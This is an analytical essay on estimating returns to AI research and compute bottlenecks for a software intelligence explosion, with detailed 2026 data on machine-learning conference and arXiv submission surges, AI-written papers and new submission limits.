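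Cobb–Douglas assumes how easily labour can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this assumption with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 under Cobb–Douglas, higher if researchers can readily make up for missing computing, and 0 if research needs the two in fixed proportions. When the input was all research computing, the estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When the input was experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10 (standard error 0.18), indistinguishable from 0. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs large experiments. If it does, a software-only explosion is impossible whatever the value of r.

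### Why forecasters still use the estimates

Chan and colleagues describe the confounding problem in their supplementary material, yet they use Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 in their main argument. They call the evidence preliminary and give reasons why estimates of r could also be too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, and leave out gains from later training and better tools. More capable AI systems may also add more to research than the same increase in numbers would. Researchers might also reduce their need for computing by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments, or by turning to methods that need fewer experiments.

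The data do omit later training, and including it would raise measured progress. The reply that more efficient algorithms relieve the shortage of computing is weaker, because they make the largest training runs more efficient too. If useful experiments have to grow with those runs, a fixed stock of chips still allows no more experiments, as Chan and colleagues concede in a note.

Another reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accepts the bottleneck and examines how soon it would bind. At an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, where labour and computing are mild complements, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before the lack of computing stopped further acceleration. (If the two inputs have equal weight, the exact ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32.) The ratio of computing to researchers has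 also changed by orders of magnitude in the past without either becoming a hard limit, which is some evidence that the bottleneck is mild. That evidence is weaker if only experiments near the frontier count, because those experiments have grown as well.

Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model, treating computing only as what runs the AI researchers, and acknowledges that the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI performance, to test for acceleration through AI's effect on research productivity. It roughly estimates that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%, and that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%, though it has risen recently.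 The paper also calls for AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Those figures would replace the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had to infer from one company's budget.

Ho and Whitfill themselves think that statistical work on existing data has yielded most of what it can, and they want experiments instead. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their discoveries. This would separate the effect of computing from that of labour, which longer or cleaner series of author counts could not do because the two have grown together throughout the historical record. They also propose checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much of software progress comes from better data. The obstacle is cost, because a test at the scale of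 the largest models needs as much computing as training one, which only a few organisations can afford.

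## Submissions in 2026, when AI helps to write the papers

Most estimates of r use data from years when people did nearly all AI research and wrote nearly all the papers. Since late 2025, AI tools have been able to do a growing share of both, and submissions to the main conferences have risen much faster than before. Authors submit papers months before a conference, so the table below uses submission deadlines rather than conference years.

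| Papers due | Conference | Submissions | Rise over the previous year's conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 59% |
| January 2025 | ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 28% |
| May 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 38% |
| September 2025 | ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 68% |
| January 2026 | ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 104% |
| May 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | – | – |
| September 2026 | ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 (unofficial) | about 207% |

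The 2026 totals come from the fact sheets of ICLR and ICML. Submissions to ICML grew by 104%, compared with 28% the year before, while growth at ICLR rose only from 59% to 68%.

The method of counting doesn't explain the rise in ICLR submissions. In its retrospective on the 2026 review process, ICLR reports that the organisers desk-rejected 779 papers, authors withdrew 5,042 and the committee decided on 13,763. These figures add up to 59 more than the official total of 19,525. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* lists 19,814 submissions, 1.5% more than the official total. Authors withdrew about a quarter of submissions in both years.

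NeurIPS does not appear to have published a main-track total for 2026. The chairs of its track for position papers, which argue a case rather than report experiments, analysed 971 submissions from 2026 and 536 from 2025. If the 2025 set was complete, that track grew by 81%, which may suggest that the main track grew too.

The figure for ICLR 2027 comes from social media. On 8 October 2026 the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) wrote that the conference had received 60,000 submissions. He attached a screenshot in which Denny Zhou, an AI researcher, wrote that this was more than all the previous years combined. The 55,972 that a description of the screenshot gives for 2026 must be the running total since 2013, because the eight ICLR totals known for 2017 to 2026 add up to 51,064. Zhou's comparison therefore puts ICLR 2027 above 55,972, which is consistent with 60,000. ICLR had posted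 no official total on its blog by 24 November, and the final number could be noticeably lower if it leaves out papers that broke the new submission limits. The rise would still be very large, since another 68% increase would have brought ICLR to only about 33,000.

Attendance did not follow submissions. At ICLR it fell by 11%, from 11,137 in Singapore to 9,954 in Rio de Janeiro, and only 7,054 of those attended in person. At ICML in Seoul, 20,456 people had registered to attend in person by the opening day, compared with a total of just over 8,000 the year before. But in-person registration sold out for the first time, so that figure reflects capacity rather than demand. If the next venue is smaller, attendance will fall even if the field keeps growing. ICML 2026 also did not require authors with accepted papers to attend, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik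 and colleagues). NeurIPS attendance will be hard to compare with earlier years because the conference, which opens on 6 December, will be split between Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

### How much of the rise came from new people

ICLR's programme chairs published the best evidence on who sent the additional papers, to explain their new limits. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no "reciprocal reviewer", an author who reviews other people's papers in exchange for having their own reviewed. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers. The committee accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee.

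More than half of the rise in ICLR submissions between 2025 and 2026 came from papers with at least one established researcher among the authors. ICLR received 19,525 submissions in 2026, 7,922 more than in 2025, and the 20% with no established researcher amount to about 3,900 papers. Even if there had been no such papers in 2025, they would account for just under half of the rise, and other submissions would still have grown by 35%. If they had made up 10% of submissions in 2025, they would account for about a third of the rise.

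That doesn't show how many new people there were. Papers with an established author can also have many new authors, and the 20% is approximate. The chairs compared author lists with the final programme committee, so a paper by experienced researchers who did not serve that year would be counted as the work of newcomers. About 40% of the papers with no reviewer among their authors came from people who submitted several such papers, which suggests that prolific newcomers produced part of the growth. A quarter of the 3,900 papers would be about 980 desk rejections, more than the 779 that ICLR reported for the whole conference. The chairs may have included papers that the organisers removed before arriving at the total of 19,525.

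The low acceptance rate suggests that an average paper from this group contained less useful research. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the rate, because ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, although a security breach exposed many names during the discussion period. By the chairs' figures, these papers made up 20% of submissions but about 9% of acceptances. The influx therefore affects a count of accepted papers less than a count of submissions, and ICLR's acceptances grew more slowly than its submissions, by 45%.

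The number of ICLR reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. This is at best a rough guide to the number of established researchers, because organisers recruit reviewers according to need and many qualified people never review. But 18% is close to the growth in computer science authors on arXiv in the preceding years, and far below 68%.

ICLR's chairs point out that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could contribute substantially to it. The earlier figures support this. If ICLR had kept growing at its 2017–2025 rate of 49% a year, it would have received about 29,000 papers for 2027. Other causes must explain the remaining 31,000 or so. The chairs expected papers without a qualified reviewer to make up a much larger share of submissions than in 2026, and they believe that established researchers as well as newcomers feel pressure to use AI to write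 more.

Resubmissions must also explain some of the rise in ICLR submissions. NeurIPS scheduled its decisions for 24 September 2026, the day before the full-paper deadline in ICLR's call, so authors who had already registered an abstract with ICLR could resubmit a rejected paper almost at once. If NeurIPS submissions doubled in 2026, the committee again rejected three quarters of them, and half of the rejected papers went straight to ICLR in both years, ICLR would have received about 8,000 more resubmissions than the year before, a fifth of its rise.

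### Papers per author on arXiv

If AI tools let each person write more papers, the effect should also appear on arXiv. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked for it in about twenty years of arXiv's records. People who had posted a paper before 2020 now have their names on clearly more papers a year, but their output is roughly flat when the credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors. New authors show no clear trend by either measure.

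So the apparent gain in productivity came mostly from longer author lists, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for computer science up to 2025. The pre-2020 authors have also had years to become heads of research groups, who put their names on many papers with or without AI. But Brand's records cover every subject on arXiv, so they could hide a change confined to machine learning. The number of papers in cs.AI more than quadrupled in recent years, a far larger increase than in any other large category.

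Brand also checked whether papers now contain more research. In a sample of about 70,000 papers, the numbers of figures, tables and theorems per paper did not jump after ChatGPT appeared. AI reviewers then examined 4,800 proofs and found, if anything, more errors in 2025 than in earlier years. Some were simple algebra mistakes that a current model can catch, so many authors were evidently not using AI even to check their work.

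In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) found no acceleration in machine learning either. The number of new papers grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026. Counting papers by the date of their latest update, rather than their first version, makes recent years look much busier than they were.

These results are hard to reconcile with the doubling at ICML in January 2026, which fell inside Goldsmith-Pinkham's second period. Authors may have submitted many papers they did not think worth posting publicly, or the two-year average may hide a surge in the last few months. Timing probably matters a good deal, because both analyses date from before mid-June. According to arXiv's announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), monthly submissions across all subjects had roughly doubled in two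 years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. The growth rates that Goldsmith-Pinkham found for economics, statistics and machine learning would produce a rise of only 30% to 42% in two years. Unless other subjects grew much faster, a large part of the increase came in the summer of 2026.

### Signs of AI in the papers

The ICLR 2026 organisers searched submissions for references to publications that do not exist, a common error of language models, and desk-rejected every paper in which they confirmed one. They did not publish the number of these rejections, but they cite them as one reason for an unusually high desk-rejection rate.

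NeurIPS has better figures for papers due in May 2026. The chairs of the position paper track used Pangram's software for detecting AI-written text, which divides a paper into stretches of 250 to 350 words and classifies each separately. It flagged every stretch in 28.2% of the position papers, up from 8.2% in 2025. In a sample from the track for evaluations and datasets, the share of papers with at least half their text flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7%.

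The exact level depends on the software's settings. When the software checked text in stretches of about 100 words, it flagged the whole text of only 2.2% of the position papers. But that setting misses a lot of AI writing, because none of the ten test papers that ChatGPT had written in full scored 100% either. The change between the two years is more reliable, because the chairs applied the same test to both.

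People may still have done the research in a paper whose prose was written by AI, and AI help can even lead them to do more of it. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR have given authors access to a Google tool that comments on drafts. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool's feedback led 31% of responding ICML authors with experimental results to run new experiments. But Agarwal and colleagues describe authors who split one piece of work into many "thinly sliced" papers, and say that generative AI has made this worse. Such papers raise the submission count with very little additional research.

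### Limits on submissions

The organisers have responded with limits, which change what the counts measure. The ICLR 2027 guidelines allow each person to appear on at most 20 papers, and on only one paper where no author is qualified to review. To qualify, an author needs at least one paper accepted by a listed, established conference or journal in machine learning, computer vision, language processing or robotics. If authors exceed either limit, the organisers reject papers at random until everyone is within it.

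The 20-paper limit should have little direct effect on the total, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The newcomer rule matters more. It limits people who work without an established colleague to one paper each, so comparisons of new and established authors at ICLR will partly reflect the rule from now on. It also gives newcomers a reason to list a qualified researcher who did little or nothing as an author, a risk the chairs acknowledge. This "gift authorship" lengthens author lists, makes established researchers look more productive and reduces the number of papers without a qualified reviewer. A fall in the share of such papers in 2027 therefore won't necessarily mean that fewer newcomers took part.

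A group of newcomers can also get around the rule by dividing up its work. Four people with four joint papers may submit only one of them, but they could submit all four if each person were listed as the sole author of one paper. That would shorten author lists, whereas gift authorship lengthens them, so the direction of the bias in authors per paper is uncertain.

Limits at one venue may push papers to others, such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year. ICLR's chairs say TMLR is trying out new reviewing rules of its own.

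In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Times Higher Education* (2026), in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, reported that total submissions still rose, from 40,363 in September to 42,152 in October. That is a 4.4% increase, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Two months of data are not enough to tell what the total would have been without the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a team can take turns submitting. It should therefore restrict people who write alone more than large groups, and it may delay papers rather than prevent them.

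### Opposite errors in research labour

The surge in submissions creates two errors for a forecaster, which push r in opposite directions. Submissions now grow faster than human effort. They grew by about 1.12 log points from ICLR 2026 to ICLR 2027. If the number of authors kept growing at 0.295 log points a year, the rate for the eight AI categories on arXiv, submissions per author must have risen 2.3-fold in a single year, and it is hard to believe that people's work increased that much.

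Treating that rise as growth in research labour makes r too low. With Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 for efficiency growth, an effort growth rate of 1.12 gives an r of 0.8, compared with 3.1 when the author count is used. Careful forecasters would not treat one exceptional year as steady growth, but including it also raises ICLR's average growth rate since 2017 from 0.40 to 0.48 log points a year, which lowers r from 2.3 to 1.9.

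Counts of people have the opposite problem, since they leave out research done by AI. Suppose that AI did none of the work in one year and a fifth of it in the next, and that human and AI work add up. Total effort would then grow by 0.22 log points more than the number of people. With the number of authors growing by 0.295, effort would grow by 0.52 and r would be 1.8 instead of 3.1. Staff counts at AI companies also leave out work done by AI, and the omission is probably larger there because those companies have the earliest access to the strongest models.

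The low acceptance rate of papers without an established author, the invented references and the splitting of work into thin papers all suggest that many AI-assisted papers contain less research than older ones. If so, the number of submissions is a poor measure of human and AI effort combined. Brand describes a similar gap in software, citing Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of finished releases.

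The simplest remedy when estimating r from past data is to leave the surge out, and theory also supports this. The shortcut r = g_A / g_I assumes that effort grows independently of software progress. Once AI does part of the research, better software adds to effort, and the shortcut cannot separate this from the effect of effort on software. Ending the series with the ICLR deadline of September 2025 avoids most of this problem.

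A forecast for 2027 still requires an estimate of how much research AI is doing now, and no public estimate for 2026 appears to be in units that could be added to a head count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* comes closest, but its rough figure is for how much AI raises research productivity, which is a different quantity. Paper counts are unlikely to provide the missing estimate, because the leading AI companies publish little of their research.
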